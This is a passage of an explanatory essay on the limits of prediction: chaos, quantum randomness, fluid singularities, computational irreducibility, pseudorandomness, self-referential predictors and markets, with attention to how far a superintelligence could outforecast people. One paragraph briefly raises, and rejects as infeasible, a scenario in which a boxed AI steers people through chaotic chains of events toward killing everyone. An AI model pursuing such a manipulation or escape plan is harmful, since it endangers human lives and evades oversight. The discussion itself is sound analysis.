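If they are right, the lowest expected Brier score any agent can ever achieve on such a photon is 0.25. This limit goes further than the one Jaynes accepted from Bohr, because the theorem covers even information that an agent obtains without disturbing anything.

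The theorem's two main assumptions are that quantum theory correctly predicts the statistics of these experiments and that experimenters can choose their settings freely. Colbeck and Renner define a free choice as one that is independent of everything except what it could itself affect. Critics have pointed out that this definition implies that, even given the extra information, the result on one side cannot depend on the setting on the other. The theorem therefore does not apply to a theory with instantaneous influences at a distance.

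### Deterministic versions of quantum theory

In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm published a version of quantum mechanics in which every particle has an exact position at all times, and a wave guides it along a determined path. An outsider who knew all the positions could predict every result. In this theory the setting of a distant measuring device can instantly affect a local particle, so the theory doesn't meet Colbeck and Renner's second assumption.

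However, Detlef Dürr, Sheldon Goldstein and Nino Zanghì argued in 1992 that an agent inside Bohm's world could never learn a particle's position more precisely than the usual quantum probabilities allow. Its instruments and memories are made of particles guided by the same wave, and anything they record about another particle is already reflected in the wave that guides that particle. The argument assumes that the particles of the universe started out distributed in the typical way. Nobody has found any that did not, but an agent that found some could make better predictions than quantum probabilities allow, and could also send signals faster than light.

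The many-worlds interpretation is deterministic in a different way. In this interpretation, both results of a two-result measurement occur, in separate branches of the universe, and a copy of the observer sees each. An agent could know the entire future of every branch and still be unable to predict, before the measurement, whether it will see the photon pass. No further fact would settle the question, because one of the agent's successors will see the photon pass and another will see it stopped. The agent can at best give each branch a weight, and these weights are the ordinary quantum probabilities.

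Heninger applies this to pinball. In quantum terms the ball is a small packet of waves, and each bounce spreads the packet at the same rate as it spreads ordinary errors. Heninger had trouble finding a published proof of this, though he and others who work on chaos consider it obvious. After a dozen or so bounces the packet is several centimetres wide, and soon afterwards it covers the whole table. On the standard interpretation, the ball then turns up in one place at random. On the many-worlds interpretation, there are branches with the ball almost anywhere. On either interpretation, a player can't know in advance where they will find the ball.

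### Singularities in the equations of fluids

Laplace also needed the laws of nature to allow only one future for each present. Recent mathematics bears on whether the standard equations of fluid flow do so. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down after a finite time. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. In both cases the flow starts smooth and no outside force acts on the fluid. Both teams relied heavily on AI, and both proofs have versions in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs by computer. For Navier–Stokes, Alpöge and Buckmaster first computed an approximate flow that repeats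 its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

At the moment of breakdown, called a singularity, some quantity in the flow becomes infinite, and the equations in their ordinary form no longer determine what happens next. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) distinguishes two possibilities. The flow might still have only one possible future, in a suitably extended sense, or it might have several. A proof that singularities exist does not show which of these is true.

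Coiculescu and Palasek (2025), in *Non-Uniqueness of Smooth Solutions of the Navier–Stokes Equations from Critical Data*, constructed a very rough starting state from which two different flows can follow, both smooth at every later moment. Determinism can therefore fail even in equations that contain no element of chance, and an agent that knew the equations and this starting state exactly could not tell which flow would follow.

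These results put no new limit on forecasts of real water or air. Real fluids consist of molecules, and the equations stop describing them well before any quantity becomes infinite. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* made this point about an earlier proof, released by OpenAI in September 2026, that needed a smooth outside force to produce the singularity. In *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, engineers and fluid-dynamics researchers told Kovac that the earlier result would change little in their work because the scenario is contrived and the equations remain good approximations in the conditions where people use them.

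Singularities also differ from chaos. Forecasts of fluids go wrong because errors grow, which happens even in perfectly smooth flows. The proofs are an impressive example of better inference because they draw new conclusions from equations more than 150 years old, but they don't help anyone forecast tomorrow's wind.

### How much the ceiling limits an advanced agent

An agent can often predict a chaotic system's statistics even when it cannot predict exactly what the system will do. A forecaster who starts from 0.5 and repeatedly squares the number and subtracts 1.9 can be certain that the result will always stay between −2 and 2, and can work out how often it will fall in any part of that range. Quantum events are similar. Nobody can say when a particular radium atom will decay, but almost exactly half the atoms in a visible speck of radium will decay within 1,600 years.

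Heninger and Johnson accept this, and think a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such regularities. They add that the statistics themselves are sometimes unpredictable, either because they drift chaotically over time or because they depend on which of several patterns the system settles into. Even then, a few regularities can survive, such as how a turbulent fluid's energy is divided between large and small eddies. The ceiling therefore applies to particular questions about a system, and an agent may be able to get what it wants by answering a different one.

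A common objection is that the argument would also rule out human planning. If planning were impossible in a world full of chaotic systems that nobody can predict, people could not build cities or land spacecraft on Mars. To conclude that a superintelligence would be hardly more capable than humans, one has to add that humans have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding. That is very hard to show, and it would mean that human science is nearly finished.

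This objection is strong against *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, which concludes that superintelligent machines may be "minimally, if at all" more capable than people are now. It is much weaker against Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that certain tasks have low ceilings and say that many others undoubtedly have ample room for improvement.

Monica Anderson in 2010 and Neil Lawrence in 2016 argued for a general limit that does not rely on chaos alone. As Sotala summarises their case in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, the world is so complex that, past a certain point, an agent needs exponentially more resources to consider a growing number of possibilities, so extra intelligence brings little benefit. They also argue that noise builds up in the agent's models the further ahead it looks. Sotala agrees that prediction has real limits,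 but replies that humans need not be near them, and that AI would not necessarily take long to go from below human ability to above it.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* offers some evidence for diminishing returns, from the chess program Stockfish. In its experiment, Stockfish searched for the best move in 100 middle-game positions, with repeated doublings of the number of positions it could examine. Beyond about half a million, each further doubling changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time. But the benchmark was a much longer search by the same program, so the experiment could not detect mistakes that Stockfish makes at any depth. The paper also reports that AlphaZero, which learned to judge positions better, easily beat Stockfish. It estimates that a player who finds a better move just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games, so small gains in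 foresight can be decisive against an opponent.

Even the pinball example, which was chosen to show how low a ceiling can be, supports Sotala's view. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can plan about three bounces ahead. An agent with atomic precision could plan twelve, four times as many. The extra bounces wouldn't help someone who needs to predict the twentieth bounce, but they would be a huge advantage over a rival who can only plan three.

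AI Impacts also doubts that humans could compete with a superintelligence, even with narrower AI tools, because people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. The group is much more confident in rejecting stories in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends, exactly as planned, in factories that kill everyone. Such a plan would at some point depend on a chaotic process whose outcome the AI could not have foreseen.

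## The view that some futures cannot be computed ahead of time

An agent that knew the exact laws of nature and the exact present would have no measurement errors for chaos to magnify. It would still have to calculate what happens next, and for some processes the calculation may take at least as long as the process itself. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many natural processes are like this, and he calls them computationally irreducible. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, defines a process as irreducible if, for almost all starting points, no way to find the result is significantly more efficient than running the process.

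### Rules with and without shortcuts

Wolfram's best-known examples are elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells holding 0 or 1 and a rule that determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Wolfram numbered the 256 possible rules from 0 to 255.

Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. This rule has a shortcut. After two steps, a cell is 1 if exactly one of the cells two places away was 1 at the start. The same is true for four steps and cells four places away, and for every power of two. To find a cell's value after 1,048,576 steps (2²⁰), a forecaster needs only two cells from the starting row.

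Under rule 110, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, except that it becomes 0 if it and both neighbours are 1. From a single 1, the next rows read 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001. The pattern keeps growing to the left, with regular stripes and irregular structures that collide, and nobody knows a general shortcut for predicting it.

There is good reason to think that rule 110 has no drastic shortcut. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that the rule is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that it can do so efficiently. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns had proved in 1965 that some long computations cannot be made much shorter. Rule 110 can carry out those too, so no method can jump ahead from every starting row with as little computation as in rule 90. More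 modest shortcuts may exist, and some starting rows are easy to predict, such as a row of 0s, which never changes.

Wolfram goes further, proposing that almost every process that isn't obviously simple is as sophisticated a computation as any other, including the thinking of anyone trying to predict it. If so, the predictor cannot work out the result before the process reaches it. But systems capable of the same computations can differ enormously in speed. A pocket calculator with enough memory could do the same computations as a supercomputer, but far more slowly.

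### Undecidable, intractable or too slow

A question is undecidable if no single method answers every case of it correctly. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop, is undecidable. Suppose a program H always answered it correctly. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running for ever if H answers "stops" and stopping if H answers "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

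Because rule 110 can simulate any program, no method can always determine whether a given pattern will ever appear in its rows. But anyone can find out whether the pattern appears in the first thousand rows by computing them. Forecasts usually have deadlines like this, so undecidability seldom limits them directly. Azadi argues that a truly autonomous agent must be unpredictable from outside, because some questions about its future are undecidable. Those questions are about whether the agent will ever do something, and an outsider may still be able to predict what it will do by a given date.

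A problem is intractable if methods for solving it exist but the computation they require grows too fast as the problem gets larger. The theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Someone who can see every friendship on Facebook wants to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Trying every group of 300 would work, but three billion users form more than 10²²⁰⁰ such groups, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. Checking a proposed group is easy because it contains only 44,850 pairs.

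The P versus NP problem asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. "Easy" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, and Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

Other calculations are merely too slow to finish before the event. In 1950 a team using ENIAC, an early electronic computer, needed about 24 hours to calculate a 24-hour weather forecast. In 2008 Peter and Owen Lynch repeated one of the team's forecasts on a mobile phone in less than a second. A computer can predict even an irreducible process if it goes through the steps faster than the process does.

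Natural processes often happen too fast to be computed ahead of time. The molecules in a litre of air collide around 10³² times a second. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ operations a second, and needed only one operation per collision, would take about three million years to simulate one second of these collisions.

### Logical uncertainty

An agent partway through a long calculation is uncertain about something that its knowledge already settles. Philosophers and computer scientists call this logical uncertainty. The 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π follows from the definition of π, but nobody knows a feasible way to find it. A sensible forecaster gives a 10% probability that it is a 7 and expects a Brier score of 0.09. The best forecast from the same information would score 0, because p is already 0 or 1. All of the expected penalty therefore comes from (q − p)², the part that better reasoning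 can remove.

Reasoning alone can sometimes remove uncertainty. Mathematicians had wondered since 1859 whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the spacing of the prime numbers, was true. The proof in November 2026 settled the question without any measurement.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for such doubts, because it requires an agent to give probability 1 to everything that follows from what it knows. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley published a method that allows for them, called logical induction, though it is far too slow to use. It sets prices on mathematical statements, as in a betting market, so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. For digits of π that take too long to compute, the price of each possible value settles at 10% unless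 some fast strategy can do better.

Solomonoff induction assumes no logical uncertainty, so no computer can carry it out. The method requires knowing what every program will print next, and some programs run forever without printing anything more. Telling these apart from slow programs would require solving the halting problem. A computer can approximate the method by running more programs for longer, but it can never determine for certain how much weight the unfinished ones will add to each possible next symbol.

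For any predictor that a computer can run, there is also a computable sequence that it cannot learn. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor at each step and printing whichever of two symbols the predictor gives the lower probability. The sequence is deterministic, yet the predictor's Brier score on it can never be better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. A more powerful predictor could learn this sequence, but the same method would produce another that it could not learn.

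### Pseudorandom numbers

Pseudorandom generators are the clearest case of a future that is settled but that outsiders cannot compute. A common design takes a secret 128-bit key as its seed, uses it to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the standard cipher AES, and joins the results. Someone with the key can compute the billionth result directly. An outsider testing 10¹⁸ keys a second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all.

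Output that looks random may still be easy to predict. The Mersenne Twister, a generator built into many programming languages, passes most statistical tests. Yet anyone who has seen 624 consecutive outputs can solve a set of simple equations for its internal state and predict every later number exactly. An observer who already has those outputs and learns this method improves their Brier score on each later bit from 0.25 to 0 without any new data.

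The security of any generator is still a conjecture, and benwr (2026) notes in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that the same is true of most cryptography. A practical method for solving every problem whose solutions are easy to check would break all such generators, because an observer can easily check a guessed seed by running the generator from it and comparing the output.

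Some designs seem safer than others. In *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, John D. Cook (2026) argues that ciphers such as AES have little mathematical structure for a new discovery to exploit, while systems based on factoring large numbers have a lot. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses affect any pseudorandom generator. They stressed that the weaknesses had always existed. People had overlooked them because their reasoning was limited.

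### A hardness assumption that failed

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition names three variables, specifies a value for each, and requires at least one of them to have its specified value. The task is to decide whether some assignment of values meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment can take 2ⁿ attempts.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps to solve the hardest cases with n variables, where c is a fixed number greater than zero. Better methods might slow this growth, but each extra variable would still multiply the work by some minimum factor greater than one.

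AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows like n × log log n / √(log n), as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). That is slightly slower than n, so no fixed c can work. The core algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) was found by an internal Claude model on 16 October with no human input. The following month, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary refutation developed with help from ChatGPT, according to John D. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

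In September 2026, someone could have argued from this hypothesis that no agent, however intelligent, would ever solve 3-SAT in fewer than 2^(cn) steps. The hypothesis was refuted a month later, and the argument failed with it. No algorithm can lower the 0.09 limit for someone who knows only which coin came out of the bag, because that limit comes from facts about the toss that the record does not contain. An outsider's limit of 0.25 on a pseudorandom bit depends on an unproved assumption, as the 3-SAT argument did, so a better algorithm might lower it. A forecaster who cannot improve on 0.25 for a stream of bits cannot tell from the score alone whether the limit comes from missing information or from the difficulty of the computation.

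Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support, though Fortnow notes that they may still be true. The new algorithm does not help with the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a list of cities, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The refutation does not settle P versus NP, because the new algorithm's running time still grows far faster than any fixed power of n.

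Unproved limits can also become theorems. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the result using the permanent of an n × n table. Calculating a permanent means picking one number from each row so that no two share a column, multiplying them, and adding up the products for every possible way of picking. The proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications required grows faster than any fixed power of n. No amount of intelligence can change that growth rate, although the proof does not rule out methods that use other operations.

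### Fast in theory and fast in practice

*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider) calculates how large a problem must be before OpenAI's algorithm saves any work. On every problem with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions), the algorithm is just an exhaustive search. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, so nobody will ever write down a problem large enough to benefit.

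Theorists classify methods as fast or slow by how the number of steps grows as problems become larger without limit. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as fast and one that takes 2ⁿ steps as slow, but the slow method takes fewer steps until n reaches about 1,000, when both need around 10³⁰⁰. A proof that P equals NP might therefore not help forecasters, if the method it supplied took something like n¹⁰⁰ steps.

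Cryptography offers another example. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, described a quantum algorithm by an Anthropic AI shortly before the company published it. The algorithm works on problems that some newer encryption relies on, and the number of steps it needs grows only a little faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It appears too slow to use even on a large quantum computer, though Aaronson warned that later work often speeds up such algorithms.

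The reverse case, a problem that is hard in the worst case but often solvable in practice, matters more for prediction. Programs already solve many large 3-SAT problems that come up in practice, although they fail on the hardest cases. When such a program reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and adds a condition that rules out repeating them. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat these programs. He adds that it is getting hard to name a practical problem, other than breaking codes, that still needs P = NP. A proof that a kind of problem is hard in the worst case is therefore weak evidence that an agent could not solve the particular case it cares about.

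### Predicting the pattern without the cells

Azadi defines irreducibility in terms of the exact result, but forecasters often need much less. Engineers can calculate the air pressure in an office, for example, without following any of the air's molecules (*Prediction*, 2010). Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether the same is true of Wolfram's automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*.

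They divided the row of cells into equal blocks, gave each block a single label, discarding the details, and looked for a new rule that would update the labels directly. According to *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), labelling the blocks and then running the new rule must give the same result as running the original automaton and then labelling the blocks.

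Rule 146 is an example. It makes a cell 1 if the cell and both its neighbours are 1, or if one neighbour is 1 and the other two cells are 0. From most starting rows, it produces an irregular pattern. Divide the row into blocks of three cells and call a block full if all three are 1. After three steps, a block is full exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were full before. A run of 101 full blocks therefore loses one block from each end every three steps. A forecaster can be certain that one full block will remain after 150 steps and none after 153, without calculating any of the surrounding cells.

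Israeli and Goldenfeld found new rules of this kind for 240 of the 256 automata, including some from each of Wolfram's classes. For Rule 110, the new rule for blocks of cells was much simpler and more predictable than the original. The result shows that an irreducible system can be predictable at some levels of detail.

The predictable features may not be useful. If each cell in rule 146 starts as 0 or 1 at random, one block in eight is full at first, one in 512 after three steps, and one in about 33,000 after six. The forecast soon becomes "almost no full blocks anywhere", which is correct but uninformative. Israeli and Goldenfeld's method also allows the new rule to be irreducible itself. The output of a strong pseudorandom generator is even less predictable. An outsider can predict that about half its bits will be 1s, but can predict no more about them than about real coin tosses.

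### Whether an agent can calculate its own horizon

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, argues that no agent can always work out how far ahead it can predict a chaotic system. To find this horizon, the agent would have to check that its forecasts stay within some tolerance from every possible starting state. Ganguly contends that the halting problem prevents this check, because the agent cannot decide whether diverging simulations will remain within the tolerance.

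The paper asserts this connection without proving it, and its own assumptions count against it. The halting problem is hard because a program may run for ever, so someone waiting for it to stop may never get an answer. Ganguly assumes that forecast errors grow at least exponentially, so they must exceed the tolerance by a certain time. An agent that knew the system's rule could check each time step in turn, and the search would end, except perhaps where an error exactly equalled the tolerance. Without the rule, the agent would lack information, which is a different problem from uncomputability.

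A weaker claim, that no agent can calculate its horizon for every system, is easier to defend. A system could behave regularly while some program runs and become chaotic if the program ever stops. An agent that could calculate its horizon for every system of this kind could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. An agent can still calculate its horizon for many systems, such as the pinball table. For others, it can estimate its horizon as weather forecasters do, by comparing its past forecasts with what happened.

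## The view that a predictor inside the world limits itself

Laplace's intelligence observes the universe from outside, but a real agent is part of the world it predicts, so its conclusions and announcements can affect what happens. These effects can make a prediction fail even if the world is deterministic and free of chaos and the agent has unlimited computing power.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish external predictability (by an observer outside the universe) from embedded predictability (by a predictor inside it). They argue that determinism guarantees only external predictability. In their example, a predictor must print 0 or 1 at a fixed time to forecast which number a second system will later choose. The second system reads the printout and always chooses the other number, so neither forecast can be correct.

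The second system does not need free will. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes red when someone feeds it the prediction "green", and green when someone feeds it "red". Ismael's box answers the objection in *Laplace's Demon* (2014) that a similar argument by Josef Rukavicka assumes people are free to choose. In Rukavicka's argument, a person asks a device whether they will watch television or listen to the radio that evening, then does the opposite.

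Knowing more about the box doesn't help the predictor. Suppose the predictor prints 0 whenever it can't find a consistent answer. Anyone can then work out that the second system will choose 1. Rummens and Cuypers point out that the predictor can work this out too, but can't print the answer without making it false. So the example limits what the predictor can announce, but the predictor may still know the outcome. A predictor that keeps its forecast sealed, as in Newcomb's problem, doesn't face this limit.

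Ismael also argues that an insider could never have all the knowledge that Laplace's intelligence needs. Deterministic laws fix the future only given the total state of the world, and however many facts an insider collects, it can't conclude from them that nothing else exists. An unnoticed body could exert a force that changes the outcome, and light from it may not have arrived yet, as with the flare on the distant star. Such surprises are rare, though, and people can predict tomorrow's tides without worrying about them.

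### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved a more general result that doesn't require a box that does the opposite of what is predicted. He began with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. Anything an agent might want to know, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is clear at noon, has a definite value in each history. An inference device consists of two functions on these histories.

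- The set-up function, X, gives the device's configuration in each history, including its data, its program and the question it has to answer.
- The conclusion function, Y, gives its answer in each history, which is always yes or no.

A device "weakly infers" a quantity if, for every value the quantity can take, some set-up guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?" The answer must be correct in every history with that set-up. The definition doesn't depend on the order of events, so it covers observing and remembering as well as predicting.

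*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives an example with only three possible histories. The version below uses the weather as the unknown quantity.

| History | Set-up | Device's answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Yes | Clear |
| B | 2 | No | Clear |
| C | 1 | No | Cloudy |

Set-up 1 always gives the right answer to "Will it be clear?", because the device answers yes in A and no in C. Set-up 2 occurs only in B, where "no" is the right answer to "Will it be cloudy?" The device therefore infers the state of the sky. But if the question is "Will your answer be no?", the device is always wrong, because it answers yes in A and no in B and C.

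The same happens with any device and any set-up. A correct answer to that question would have to be yes exactly when it is no. No device can therefore infer its own conclusion, which is enough to prove that every device fails on some question.

In a deterministic universe, the same question can be about the future. Suppose the device must answer at eleven o'clock whether the universe will be outside a certain set of states at noon. The set contains every state that the laws of physics could produce at noon if the device displayed "yes" at eleven. The device can't answer correctly, however much time or computing power it has. Wolpert notes that even a program that already contains the right answer wouldn't help, and neither would a team of other devices, because the whole team counts as one device with its own unanswerable question.

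The second theorem concerns two devices that Wolpert calls distinguishable, meaning that every set-up of one can occur together with every set-up of the other. Two such devices cannot both infer each other, though one may be able to infer the other. If both could, the first would have a set-up that makes its answer match the second's, and the second would have a set-up that makes its answer the opposite of the first's. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both set-ups, and in that history the two answers would have to be both the same and different.

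### How narrow the theorems are

Wolpert's first theorem shows that every device has some question it cannot answer, but it does not show that there is a question no device can answer. Wolpert also proved that for any quantity there is a device that infers it, though this is only weakly reassuring, because his definition counts answers that are right by accident. He accepts that the limits are often irrelevant, since people usually care about particular questions. The first theorem allows for an agent that forecasts every eclipse, earthquake and election correctly and fails only on questions about its own answers.

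Allowing for chance weakens the second theorem too. Wolpert constructed two distinguishable devices that infer each other with accuracy arbitrarily close to perfect. This is possible because the set-ups that cause the contradiction must be able to occur together, but the probability that they do can be tiny. A substantial limit returns if the set-ups are statistically independent. Suppose each device has two equally likely set-ups, and score its accuracy from 0 for guessing to 1 for always being right. The product of the two scores then cannot exceed a quarter. For example, both devices can score one half by answering one of two questions about the other perfectly and guessing at the second.

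*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a laboratory experiment based on the first theorem. A predictor receives a full description of the experiment and has a fixed time to forecast which of two detectors a photon will trigger. A controller reads the forecast and adjusts the optical path to send the photon to the other detector. In the ideal version, the result is certain once the controller has acted, so quantum randomness does not cause the forecast to fail.

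The experiment must contain its own complete description. This is possible, because a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 shows how to write a program that can use its own full text. But a machine cannot run a complete step-by-step simulation of itself and finish early, because the simulation would have to include its own work of simulating.

Wani and colleagues propose blocking the path by which the forecast can affect the event. A laboratory may store the description or use it to configure later runs, but must not let it influence any control that can change the result of the current run. This removes the contradiction but sacrifices some flexibility. It also suggests a way to recognise the problem elsewhere, which is to check whether the forecast can affect the event. A central bank's forecast of inflation can, because it reaches the people who set prices, whereas an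 astronomer's forecast of an eclipse has no effect on the moon.

### What people will know and what they are told

The philosopher Karl Popper applied a related idea to history in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no scientific method can predict this growth, so none can predict the course of history. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him as writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Mises Wire explains that anyone who could predict a piece of future knowledge would already have it, so it would not be future knowledge.

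This argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, but people can often forecast that a discovery will happen without making it. A mathematician could bet that someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2030 without any idea how to prove it. *Historical Laws* judged Popper's verdict on historical prediction premature, and *Popper vs macrohistory* (Sandberg, 2021) discusses where his critique goes too far.

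The word "we" also matters, because Popper's argument limits only what each mind can foresee of its own knowledge. A teacher can predict what her pupils will work out next week because she already knows it. An agent that knew much more than humanity could predict some human discoveries in the same way.

In 1950, Popper tried to show that a machine could not predict its own future. In one of his arguments, a computer has to predict whether it will later be able to answer a mathematical question that it cannot decide. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better predictor could reject mathematical questions with an error message, which it could easily predict.

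The British brain scientist Donald MacKay considered what happens when people learn of predictions about themselves. In *Man as a Mechanism*, MacKay (1960) imagined a super-scientist who shows someone a written description of their own brain. If it describes the part that controls breathing, the excitement of reading it may change their breathing. But the scientist can allow for this and eventually find a description that becomes accurate once the person reads it.

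MacKay thought this would be impossible for the part of the brain that takes in the description. Reading the description changes that part, so it goes out of date as soon as the person believes it. Onlookers could be right to believe a description that its subject would be wrong to believe. MacKay's *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970) contrasts this with eclipse forecasts, which anyone who accepts the theory and the data must also accept.

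But the scientist could try to describe the brain as it will be after the person has read the description, as with breathing. MacKay doesn't prove that no such description exists. Whether one exists depends on how the brain responds to each possible description. Even if none exists, the scientist can predict the person's decision correctly by keeping the prediction secret.

### Opponents who predict back

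In the cases so far, the system had to see the prediction before it could defy it, but an intelligent opponent can anticipate a forecast and defeat it without ever seeing it.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. The first wins a pound from the second if the coins match, and loses a pound if they differ. Suppose the second player shows heads 60% of the time. If the first player notices this, they can always show heads and win 60% of the rounds, for an average profit of 20p a round. The second player can prevent this only by showing heads exactly half the time, without any pattern. Then no opponent, however intelligent, can expect to win more than half the rounds. The best forecast for each round is a 50% chance of heads, with an expected Brier score of 0.25.

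People can choose to be unpredictable in this way, but they are bad at it. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a simple machine that looked for patterns in its opponents' play. It won about 53% of nearly 9,800 rounds against people, far more than luck would explain. A much more intelligent agent would presumably do better against someone making choices in their head. It would lose this advantage if the person started choosing by coin toss, unless it could also measure the toss.

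The limit applies when one side gains from predicting the other and the other loses by being predicted, as in matching pennies. Most encounters are not like this. For example, two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road both want to be predictable, and intelligence helps them coordinate.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some games two rational players can't learn to predict each other's behavior, even over many rounds and whatever learning method they use. Foster and Young changed the payoffs in a repeated game of matching pennies by small random amounts, so that each player knew only their own payoffs.

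In rough outline, a rational player has a break-even point, the probability of heads from the opponent at which both choices are equally good. If the player's forecast is even slightly above or below this point, one choice is better, and the player makes it for certain. Private payoffs make it very unlikely that the forecast exactly equals the break-even point, so players nearly always make definite choices, and a forecast near 50% is badly wrong about them. If one player learns to predict those choices and exploits them, the other has a reason to change. Foster and Young showed that forecasts are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time and do not settle down however long the game continues.

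The theorem requires perfect rationality. In 2003 Foster and Young showed that players who are only almost rational can come close to predicting each other's behaviour most of the time. Each player holds a hypothesis about the other, tests it regularly against recent play and picks a new one when it fails. The theorem also doesn't rule out a strong player predicting a weak one. Competition between equally capable agents may therefore be less predictable than an encounter between an advanced agent and a human.

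### Why good forecasters make prices unpredictable

In financial markets, many forecasters compete. Suppose a share costs £100 today and every trader can work out that it will be worth £110 next week. They will buy immediately, until the price is close to £110. The predicted rise therefore happens today, and next week's price changes will depend mostly on news that nobody has yet.

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the argument a mathematical form in *Proof That Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965). If today's price equals the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probabilities given everything traders know, then nobody with the same information can expect the price to rise or fall on average. Random-looking prices can therefore indicate that traders are forecasting well. This account ignores interest and the extra return that investors require for taking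 risks.

There is some direct evidence that forecasters weaken the patterns they find by acting on them. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) examined 97 characteristics that academic studies had found to predict share returns. Investment strategies based on them earned 26% less after the period the studies covered, and 58% less after publication. The first drop suggests some patterns were partly flukes. The larger drop after publication suggests investors read the studies and traded on them.

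Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that prices have to remain somewhat predictable. If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, traders would earn nothing from research and would stop paying for it. An agent with better information or better inference than its rivals could therefore profit from prices that look random to them. But its purchases would push prices towards its forecast, so its advantage would shrink as it traded more. Competition from many equally good agents would remove most of the remaining advantage.

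### Forecasts that change their subject

Publishing a forecast can make it false or true. A warning of heavy traffic may keep so many drivers at home that the roads are quiet. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, described the opposite case, in which a sound bank fails because its customers hear that it will fail and withdraw their money.

Suppose a city publishes a forecast of f cars a minute on a bridge, and drivers respond so that the actual traffic is 80 − 0.5f. A forecast of 80 brings only 40 cars, because many drivers avoid the bridge. A forecast of 40 brings 60. To come true, the forecast must satisfy

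f = 80 − 0.5f,

which gives 1.5f = 80, or f of about 53. This is a fixed point, a forecast that causes the outcome it describes. Every other forecast is wrong.

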